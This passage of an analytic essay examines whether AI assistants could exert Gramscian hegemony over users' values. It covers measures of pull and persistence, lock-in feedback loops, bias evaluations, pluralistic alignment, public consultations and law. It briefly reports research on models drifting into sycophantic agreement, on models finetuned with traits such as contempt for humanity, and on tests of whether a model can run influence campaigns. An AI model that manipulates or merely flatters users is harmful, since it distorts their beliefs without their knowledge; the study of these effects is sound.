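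The common-sense premise requires different assistants to share defaults. As the dispute over the time metaphors showed, a measure of similarity means little without a human comparison. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), from the studio that ran the election test of Grok and GPT, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories in a single word, usually eight times each. It counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. When asked for a tree, the models answered oak 95 per cent of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with human answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Models from the big American and Chinese laboratories were about equally conformist. But virtue was among the least concentrated categories, and its most common answer, honesty, made up only 23 per cent of responses. Agreement on categories such as trees may therefore be a poor guide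 to agreement about values.

The same counting would work for advice. Researchers could ask many assistants about the mother who has fallen, record which consideration comes first in each answer, and calculate the effective number of answers, a statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors. If the answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which equals 3 when three answers are equally common. If 80 per cent of the assistants' answers began with independence, 10 per cent with safety and 10 per cent with family duty, the effective number would be 1.9. If a sample of people split 40, 30 and 30 among the same considerations, theirs would be almost 3.

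The influence premise needs two indicators. Pull is the difference that an assistant's default makes to what users believe, and persistence is how much of that difference remains after they stop using it. The evidence on persistence conflicts. Teng and colleagues found lasting changes in moral values, but they had directed the chatbots to push users one way. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as "thinking partners" for people deciding what advice to give in a dilemma. The 200 participants' priorities shifted towards values centred on the self, but only temporarily. The comparison group read a fixed AI answer to the same dilemma, so the study measured the effect of conversing and would have missed any effect that the content of the answers had equally on both groups.

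Consent is harder to measure, because people cannot easily report what they take for granted. Researchers can start by asking whether someone holds a belief and whether she thinks most other people hold it. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes a framework of this kind that Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts developed using ratings from 2,046 people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* applied the same two questions to 4,407 statements. A belief that nearly everyone holds, and expects others to hold, is a good candidate for what Gramsci called common sense. But someone can know that a view is popular and still see its faults, so a third question should ask her to name a reasonable alternative.

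A fourth question should be where her view came from, though her answer may be wrong. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants tried to recall which ideas and elaborations they had produced themselves and which had come from AI. When AI had supplied only the idea, the odds of correctly attributing the elaboration were 65 per cent lower than when people had done everything themselves. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. Researchers would therefore need records of the conversations to check the answers. They would also need a comparison with views picked up from friends or newspapers, whose origins people may forget just as easily.

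None of these indicators measures leadership. One way to measure it could be to compare subjects in which developers have a stake with subjects in which they have none. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because developers have a stake in it. Sam Altman chairs OpenResearch, a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI. If assistants leaned towards their developers' interests on such subjects, and users followed, that would provide some of the evidence the leadership premise lacks.

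| Indicator | Premise it tests | Result that would count against hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All four | Few people ask assistants about the subject |
| Similarity of defaults | Common sense | Assistants' answers vary as much as people's do |
| Taken-for-grantedness | Consent | Users can name a good alternative and know that their view came from the assistant |
| Developers' stake | Leadership | Defaults favour developers no more where they have something to gain |
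| Pull | Influence | People with different assistants end up with the same views |
| Persistence | Influence | The difference vanishes soon after people stop |

### A model of pull and return

A simple model shows how pull and persistence combine. Imagine a scale from 0, for people who think children should take in an ageing parent, to 100, for people who think the parent's independence comes first. A user starts at b₀, and the assistant's default is m. Each week the assistant moves her from her current position, b, by a(m − b), a fixed fraction of the distance that still separates her from the default. Her family, friends and upbringing move her back towards her starting point by d(b₀ − b). Her position the following week is therefore:

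b + a(m − b) + d(b₀ − b)

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses an equation of the same form for simulated people and identifies it as a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In that model, each person has an innate opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that other people can influence (*Opinion Dynamics*, 2025). Here the assistant is the only outside influence.

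The user's belief stops changing when the two pulls balance, which happens when a(m − b) = d(b − b₀). Solving for b gives a long-run shift of a/(a + d) × (m − b₀). Even a weak pull toward m can therefore produce a large shift if the pull back toward b₀ is weaker still. After t weeks, a fraction 1 − (1 − a − d)ᵗ of the shift has occurred.

Suppose, for illustration, that b₀ is 40, m is 70, a is 0.01 and d is 0.04. In the first week the assistant moves the user by 0.3 points, which she would hardly notice. In the long run she moves by 0.01/0.05 × 30, or 6 points. She moves only about 2 points in the first eight weeks, so an experiment of that length would capture about a third of the eventual effect. The spread of users' opinions also eventually shrinks by 20 per cent, because each user keeps only d/(a + d), or 80 per cent, of her original distance from the others. If 30 per cent of people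 use the assistant, start from the same average as everyone else and influence nobody, the population's average eventually moves by 1.8 points.

The result depends heavily on d, and experiments imply different values for it. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, 60 per cent of the shift remained after three weeks, which implies that d is about 0.16. In the British persuasion experiments, 1.9 of the 12.9 points remained after five to ten months, which implies that d is between 0.04 and 0.08. People may return most of the way quickly and the rest slowly, a pattern that a single constant cannot reproduce. With d at 0.16, the 6-point shift in the example would be less than 2 points.

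The effect of the hidden argument about basic income also seems to have faded fast. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one within a week, and 0.034 overall. These groups may have differed in other ways, since participants' own behaviour determined who was in them.

An assistant's influence can also divide people. Imagine two equally large groups that start at 30 and 50, with a and d as before.

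| Assistants' defaults | Groups end at | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 and 50 | 40 | 20 |
| One default of 70 for everyone | 38 and 54 | 46 | 16 |
| Defaults of 10 and 70, with each group choosing the nearer | 26 and 54 | 40 | 28 |
| One default that follows the average of all users | 32 and 48 | 40 | 16 |

With a single default of 70, both groups move in the same direction and come closer together, as they would under hegemony. With opposed defaults, the pull is just as strong but the groups polarise, and each developer leads at most its own camp. This is a realistic possibility now that Grok and GPT recommend opposite candidates when forced to choose. If the default merely follows its users, they converge on their own average, which is homogenisation because nobody has led them. A survey that reported only the average would show no change in the last two cases.

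The model omits people's influence on each other. Non-users would pick up some of the default from users, so the average might move by more than 1.8 points. People also differ in how easily they change their minds, and someone far from the default may reject it outright instead of being influenced more strongly. A child who grows up with an assistant may have no original position to return to.

Assistants that adapt to each user do not fit the model either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that closely matches a person's preferences and then stays fixed. The person comes to trust it and use it more, and its growing influence ties them to their past preferences.

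The largest omission may be that opinions change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a user starts at 40, which is also the assistant's default position, while the people around her move to 60 and influence her to follow. She ends up at 56. Surveys taken before and after would show only that she had moved 16 points. It would take a comparison with non-users to reveal that the assistant had kept her 4 points closer to her old outlook.

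### When models learn from text they have influenced

Defaults also change because developers keep training new models, partly on text that older models helped to write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of the web pages open to automated collection contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranged from 11.6 per cent on the sites most central to the web's network of links, such as the Internet Archive and WordPress.org, to 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites. A developer that favours well-known sites would therefore collect less of this text.

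*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a second route, through people. If a woman has absorbed an assistant's way of talking about families, a post she writes without its help will carry that way of talking into the next model's training data as human writing, which no AI detector could reliably filter out.

Training models on other models' output does not necessarily amplify their traits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous ones' output. The traits usually persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials that used free-form documents showed amplification. A trait reliably grew only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, and it mostly stopped growing when they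 restarted each round from the original model. Developers who continually update a product on what users prefer may therefore run a greater risk of amplification than developers who only collect text from the web. The variety of models also matters. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found that dividing the training data among several models preserved their performance better over ten rounds than using a single model did.

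*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of the feedback loop between an assistant and its users. Each user makes her own observations of some fact and tells the assistant what she believes. The assistant combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. The user treats this as independent evidence, although it includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. With N − 1 users, let λ₁ be the weight the assistant gives each user and λ₂ the weight each user gives the assistant. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, the group becomes confident of a false answer and never settles on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

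This result is much bleaker than the one the pull-and-return model gives for a default that follows its users. In that model, users' original positions exert a constant pull on them, whereas in the model by Qiu and colleagues, users' confidence in the shared answer grows so fast that it outweighs whatever they observe for themselves. The danger of lock-in therefore depends largely on whether people keep sources of belief that the assistant's influence cannot outweigh.

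Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played users and another copy played an authority that summarised their beliefs and reported them back. The simulated users converged on a view near one extreme on all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. The simulated users began in two camps on this question, but their opinions were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. However, the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Language models may also agree with one another more readily than people do.

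For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They removed suspected automated use, extracted the concepts about morality, politics or religion from users' messages, and measured how varied those concepts were. They reasoned that if each new version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, variety should begin to fall faster when the site switched versions. This happened at all three switches they could study. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, updates were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

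Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they are unsure why the drops occurred. People might use a new version for different tasks. People can also ask a chatbot about fewer moral subjects while their opinions remain as varied as before.

### What television research found

Communication researchers have looked for a similarly slow influence since the 1970s, when George Gerbner developed cultivation theory. It holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television presents it. Crime was at least ten times as common in prime time as in reality, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. Gerbner compared similar groups of light and heavy viewers and measured how many more of the heavy viewers gave the "television answer". In an example from *A First Look*, a guide for students of communication, heavy viewers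 thought 5 per cent of society worked in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1 per cent.

The effects of television viewing on beliefs are small and steady. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 results from 406 samples and found an average effect size of 0.107. *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, an earlier analysis by Morgan and Shanahan, found 0.09. Read as a correlation, 0.107 means that viewing accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in what people believe. The pull-and-return example would produce a similar correlation between using an assistant and holding its view, about 0.11 for a 6-point shift among 30 per cent of the population, if opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points.

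It is difficult to identify the cause of a correlation this small. A pensioner in a rough neighbourhood may watch television every evening because she is already afraid to go out. People who are younger, richer or more individualist may similarly be more likely to become heavy users of AI assistants. Hermann and colleagues also found that total viewing had a stronger effect than viewing of particular genres, although this stronger effect has weakened over time. If assistants work the same way, researchers who study only political conversations will miss most of the influence.

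Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, addressed the problem of attribution by using a historical accident. Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s. When Berlusconi entered politics in 1994, his party did better among people who had received the network early, and the effect lasted for five elections. Mediaset's early programmes were pure entertainment, so viewers had no political message to notice or resist. Even an eight-year study would have missed the effect, because the party did not yet exist.

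People who had watched Mediaset as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, which seems to have made them more receptive to Berlusconi's rhetoric. The network may have changed its viewers without moving them towards any view it broadcast. Researchers who measured only the distance between users' opinions and an assistant's defaults would miss a similar effect from an assistant.

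### Study designs

Governments have sometimes blocked AI assistants, which lets researchers compare people with and without access. Italy's government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy and lifted the ban about four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. This method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the countries without a ban from the change in the country with one. It assumes that all the countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban, and *Beyond Code* acknowledges that the three countries' users may have differed.

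People can also get around bans. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable drop in output that soon ended as Italians found ways round the block. Beliefs probably change more slowly than output, which can change overnight. If the pull-and-return example were accurate and every user had already moved the full 6 points, four weeks without the assistant would undo less than 1 point.

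Model updates affect far more people than bans do. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and moved its users to GPT-5 at short notice, which *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) calls a rare natural experiment. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used the GPT-5 release to study an online community of people with AI partners. It tested whether the mood and topics of their posts changed abruptly on the release day and, separately, whether the trend changed afterwards. The same method could track opinions. But an update changes many things at once, and if everyone switches on the same day, there is no comparison group. A model's behaviour may also change at times other than the release date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that models' behaviour changed dramatically between mid-August and early October behind the same interface, and that the version for software developers behaved very differently from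 the chat product.

Panel surveys, in which researchers question the same people year after year, could show whether someone's views changed after she began to use an assistant. The researchers can include non-users and ask people to name alternatives to their own views. But panel surveys share the main weakness of cultivation research, because people choose how much to use an assistant. They also needed to begin before most people had tried one.

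Conversation logs record what the assistant told people, which surveys cannot recover, and they can show how users' habits change. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 WildChat users as they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing of requests had settled before the switch, but afterward it varied about as much as a typical newcomer's. Habits formed with one model may therefore loosen when people switch to another. But the only thing logs record about users is what they type, and they leave out people who don't use assistants.

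Random assignment deals best with the problem of attribution. Researchers could give some people an assistant that puts independence first and others an assistant that puts family duty first, and let both groups ask whatever they liked. If the defaults were 70 and 10, and a and d were as in the example, the groups would be about 4 points apart after eight weeks and 11 after a year. Researchers would then take the assistants away and measure how much of the gap remained.

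The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this is feasible. Its final survey had 2,566 respondents and a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 0.018 standard deviations, which would be about half a point if opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points. A year-long study with the same precision could usually detect a pull one-tenth as strong as the assumed one. Regular surveys during that year would also help, because under the model, the gap should grow quickly at first and then level off. Velez and colleagues found no clear growth in their weekly surveys, but their effect may have been too small for any to show.

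All participants would have to use their assistants equally. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days, and several of their attitudes to AI changed mainly because of repeated exposure. Without a comparison group using an unpersonalised assistant, the researchers might have attributed those changes to personalisation. Assigning whole offices or year groups would also be better than assigning scattered individuals, because the study would then capture how participants influence each other.

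Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run randomised experiments, because they already have users and long records of their conversations. But a company would be testing the influence of its own product and could decide what to publish. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers before they appear.

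## Ways to constrain an assistant's predominance

Companies and governments are already trying to limit how assistants influence people's opinions, without waiting for year-long trials. Some remedies change the assistant's answers, some tell users more about those answers, and others give people a different assistant or more practice in disagreeing with the one they have. From Gramsci's point of view, it matters who can change the assistant's defaults once a remedy is in place. If only the developer can, users may get fairer answers without gaining any say over them.

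### Neutral answers

The two best-known tests of political neutrality appeared in the autumn of 2025. By then, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration's purchasing rules and public complaints about bias had become a business risk for the whole industry.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested four of the company's models on about 500 questions. These covered 100 topics, with five versions for each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One neutral question was "Are young moms happy?", and its strongly conservative counterpart described young women as "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models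 were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Strongly liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Since most requests have nothing to do with politics, this figure is a poor guide to bias in political responses. The estimate rests on OpenAI's own definition of bias, as The Decoder points out, and on a method developed mainly for American English. The evaluation left out web search, although Grok's preference for Republican candidates seemed to come largely from what it retrieved. A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeated the promise to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control", but gave no newer scores.

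Anthropic published its own test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a month after OpenAI's. It used 1,350 pairs of requests that differ in political direction, such as two on health care, one from a Democratic and one from a Republican point of view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had answered both with equal depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, the two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 and 96 per cent for two newer Claude models in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, against 94.9 for its predecessor, because it treated requests for funny political stories and for persuasion more evenly.

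A model can score high on this test by writing equally good essays for each side, yet still favour one side when asked for a recommendation. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models, but a later Grok nearly always recommended the Republican when researchers made it choose. Although these were different versions, a single model could produce both results.

Using models as graders raises another difficulty. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of consistency, but models that learned from much the same text could also agree because they miss the same faults. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which GPT-5 rated a pair even-handed although one answer sounded helpful without engaging with the request. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots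 Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a harsher outside assessment, in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI judged that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. The 90 per cent figure combines three different faults, so Forum AI's results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

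Even a perfect score would not settle where the political middle is. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that moderate views are a political position like any other, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. They imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. An assistant that avoids the question by giving the current figure, 30 per cent, may seem to endorse it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because educational institutions, for example, inevitably tilt the social climate.

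Somebody also has to decide which questions an assistant should treat neutrally. When Fisher and colleagues turned the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, GPT-4o answered 64.6 per cent of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its answers, as if the rights were still in dispute. Neither approach is neutral between people who think these rights are settled and people who don't.

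Anthropic has trained its models on a set of character traits, and Gramsci would probably have objected most to the one that reads in part, "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". The trait protects users from a preachy assistant and is a reasonable response to the fear of mass persuasion. But a user's perspective already comes from schools, newspapers and perhaps years of assistants' answers, and an assistant that never challenges it helps to keep it in place.

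### Published values

Developers can also publish the values they want their assistants to have and let people judge those values. OpenAI first released its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and a much longer one, which explains its reasons, in January 2026.

Fisher and colleagues propose a short "political nutrition label". It would show a model's lean on economic and social questions separately, list possible sources of that lean, and vary by country. They leave open whether companies, governments or users should write it.

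The experiments with warnings suggest that people resist a slant mainly when they know its direction, which they can't learn from a long statement of principles. A more useful disclosure would be something like "in four out of five answers about ageing parents, this assistant puts independence first". The daughter could read that in five seconds and disagree with it.

However, companies cannot disclose defaults they have never noticed. A constitution records what its writers intended, so a reader would learn nothing from it about defaults that came from the training text.

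Publication is still useful, and Gramsci's notes on grammar help explain why. A written grammar has an author whom people can ask to defend it, unlike the unwritten norms of speech. Similarly, a critic can quote a sentence of the Model Spec to OpenAI and demand that the company either follow it or change it. Journalists, researchers and rivals are more likely to do this than ordinary users, but they can do it on users' behalf.

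### Several views in place of one

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines pluralistic alignment as the capacity to represent and navigate several possibly conflicting value systems within one AI framework. According to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues named its three main forms in 2024. The example of the mother who has fallen twice this winter illustrates how differently the three forms work.

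An Overton-pluralistic assistant presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that people consider acceptable in public. Such an assistant would tell the daughter that some families start from the mother's right to run her own life and look at alarms and home help, others think a child should take her in, and others would put her safety first and visit care homes this month.

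A steerable assistant adopts the values a user or operator specifies. If a daughter asking about her parents' care wrote that in her family children look after their parents, the assistant would begin with which relatives live nearby and how they could share the work, and mention paid care last.

A distributional assistant gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Suppose that 40 per cent of people in a daughter's country would start their answer to her question with independence, 30 per cent with safety and 30 per cent with family duty. If a hundred daughters asked the same question, each would see only one answer, which would start with independence for about forty of them, safety for about thirty and family duty for about thirty.

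Companies' usual post-training works against the distributional form. *PERSPECTRA* cites studies in which training on human preferences concentrated a model's survey answers on a few options. Some researchers have tried to restore the variety by having several models collaborate or by adapting one model to a group using a few examples of its members' preferences.

All three forms of pluralism (Overton, steerable and distributional) leave someone in charge of the range of views an assistant offers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that pluralistic methods still define which perspectives are "in bounds", or else follow a supposed distribution of public opinion. An Overton answer can easily turn into the "stereotyped variety" that Murru and Selva found in answers about surrogacy. A steerable answer may create an echo chamber around each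 user, and it does nothing for people who never state their values. The distributional form is the most conservative of the three. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriages between black and white people. An assistant matched to that population would have encouraged very few such couples and discouraged the rest until opinion changed for some other reason.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) identifies a different weakness, which is that a model can cover a wide range of views across all its users and still just agree with each user. In a small test on contested values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted towards agreement but seldom revised their answers well. The paper recommends that a model state the limits of its perspective, point out conflicts of value, and change its answer on principled grounds instead of under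 pressure. It might tell the daughter that its list assumes her mother's independence comes first and that her brother may see this as a matter of duty. It would reorder the list if she gave it a reason, but not because she sounded annoyed.

That would at least make the default visible when it matters. It would also help if the assistant considered who holds each view and what they can do about it, since the mother has to live with the result but isn't in the conversation. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that designers account for this by modeling roles, institutions and power as well as viewpoints.

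### Asking the public

Companies have also asked members of the public to choose an assistant's values. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements that had support across the main opinion groups into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the public constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and was about as capable.

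The method left out proposals that divided the participants, such as those ranking individual liberty against collective welfare. This is a sensible rule for writing a document that most people can accept, but the model still has to rank liberty and welfare whenever someone asks about an ageing parent. Its answer then comes from the training text, which nobody voted on.

OpenAI ran a larger exercise in 2025, in which more than 1,000 people from many countries ranked possible answers to contested requests. It compared their rankings with the Model Spec, found broad agreement, and made some changes to the Spec where they disagreed. But people who rank answers can only choose among those they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers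 of 21 leading models. If all four candidate answers begin with the mother's independence, someone who would begin with duty can't show that by ranking them. Deliberately generating more varied answers helps, while collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem.

A company that runs a consultation can "educate" consent, as Gramsci thought the state did. It decides whom to ask, which answers to show them and which results to adopt. Anthropic took one principle from the 2023 exercise, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution it used for Claude 3. More recent efforts are even more selective. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum, and Anthropic has asked three outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project, to review how its models handle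 political expression. None of these arrangements lets the people consulted overrule the company.

### Models that someone else controls

Zuckerman's preferred remedy is to build assistants from texts that other communities choose. His main example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that has broadcast in te reo Māori since 1990 and wanted a computer to transcribe its three decades of recorded speech. Its staff explained machine learning to gatherings of elders and got their consent before collecting anything. They then held a contest between canoe racing teams to see which could record the most phrases. As Zuckerman tells it, 2,500 speakers produced 300 hours of labelled recordings in ten days. The resulting model transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy, and learners can use an app built on it to compare their pronunciation with the voices of elders.

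This project gave a community control over a technology it needed, but a transcription model does not advise people on matters such as caring for ageing parents, and Zuckerman thinks the collection is probably too small to train a large language model with current methods. Success can also attract the companies that a community wanted to avoid. When OpenAI released a speech-recognition model in 2022 that had learned some Māori from recordings on the web, Te Hiku's developers called it another case of colonisation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that many Indigenous groups do not want anyone to collect their data and opinions for AI at all. Representing these groups in an assistant that everyone uses would not address their objection.

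Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a full language model, in September 2025, with its weights, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its data. About 40 per cent of its training text is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly six million hours of processor time. A rich country can afford that, but most language communities have far less than the €13.5 million the Netherlands put into a national model, GPT-NL, in 2023.

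Making an alternative available also doesn't mean people will use it. Swiss companies can run Apertus through the telecoms firm Swisscom, and anyone can try it on a non-profit website, but it has nowhere near the billion or so people who use ChatGPT or Gemini. The gap in quality between such alternatives and the leading models is hard to close. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) cites a test in which the best models scored 80.7 per cent in English but only 57.0 in Yoruba and 58.6 in Wolof, so speakers of those languages have good reason to want something better. But on the same test, some smaller models, the only kind a poor community could afford to train, scored as low as 0.6 per cent on African languages.

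A national model can also reflect the outlook of the people who run the nation. Apertus's developers wrote it a charter that draws on Swiss traditions such as consensus, federalism and neutrality. Many Swiss people would approve of the charter, but it is still an official idea of what Switzerland stands for. Gramsci, who grew up speaking Sardinian, would have wanted to know what a government's Italian model did for Sardinians.

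Fisher and colleagues think a variety of biased systems could approximate neutrality across the market, with people comparing them as they compare newspapers. They add that people would need to know each system's bias, and that most current models lean the same way. The best-known attempt so far at a politically different assistant is Musk's. If people mostly choose the assistant that suits them, assistants with opposed defaults would drive them apart, as happened in the pull-and-return model. Alternatives still reduce a single company's leadership, whether or not they broaden anyone's outlook.

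### Law

Legislators have fewer places to intervene in generative AI than they had in broadcasting. *Epistemic Subordination* argues that generative AI will largely set the baseline of public deliberation, yet has "no editorial gate to regulate and no discrete decision to review". Europe, the United States and China have each tried a different approach.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Default values would rarely fall under the ban. Listing home help before residential care, for example, is hardly deceptive. Even if a court disagreed, someone would have to show that the order had appreciably impaired the daughter's ability to make an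 informed decision, that she would otherwise have decided differently, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The second condition requires Lukes's comparison, which is as hard to make in court as in social science.

A default that millions of users would endorse if asked breaks no rule. A hidden instruction to recommend one chain of care homes would make a stronger legal case, because it has an evident purpose and a possible victim, and the law is designed for wrongdoing of this kind. Companies' own tests have a similar focus. In its September system card, Anthropic measured the risk of harmful manipulation partly by whether a model could run an influence campaign on simulated people.

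In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech makes it difficult to regulate what assistants say, as Fisher and colleagues note, but the government can choose what it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply it. Language models agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

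The word "intentionally" leaves out most of what worries Gramscians, since an assistant can put independence before duty without anyone at the company having decided that it should. The minimum requirements are also modest. A vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, instructions and a way for users to complain. Agencies that want more can request the results of bias tests, the system prompt, and details of any changes made to satisfy another government's regulations. The last item shows some awareness that states compete over these values.

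Later steps have made the duty firmer. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May to include the principles in all new orders for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft required contractors only to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system was unbiased, while the June revision requires them to ensure it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the GSA took comments on the revision until 3 August.

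Under these rules, officials from the party that holds the White House judge what counts as ideology, and an agency can end a vendor's contract if the vendor refuses to correct its model. Companies could limit the effect to government by giving agencies separate system instructions, which the guidance allows. But training one model for everybody is cheaper, and a developer that wants federal business may prefer defaults that will not offend those officials.

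The simplest case is China, where the Interim Measures for generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values since August 2023. Under a technical standard for checking this, a provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The provider must also keep a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Chinese models still answer moral questions similarly to American ones, so the rules seem to affect what a model says about the Party more than what it says about moral topics such as how to treat parents.

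| Law | Position in late 2026 | Would it reach an unexamined default? | Who gains a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Applied since February 2025 | Very rarely | Courts and regulators, in cases of serious harm |
| US order on "woke AI" | Guidance in effect; GSA contract clause in draft | No, unless a developer intended it | Federal purchasing officials |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Yes, if the state objects to it | The state |

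None of the three gives users or communities a say. The American disclosure rules come closest to dispersing control, because if agencies published the bias results and system prompts they collected, people who disagree with the government could use them too. Otherwise, the American and Chinese rules shift control towards the state. A Gramscian would add that states have always been part of the problem, since they already support the companies whose assistants they want to correct.

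### Users who can argue back

The remaining remedy is to help people question what they read. Gramsci wrote that "every relationship of 'hegemony' is necessarily an educational relationship" (p. 350), and he thought that in a good one the teacher always learned from the pupil too. He wanted a single kind of free school to give every child a general education until fifteen or sixteen, replacing a system that prepared the poor for trades and the rich for government. He thought democracy had to mean that every citizen "can 'govern'" (p. 40).

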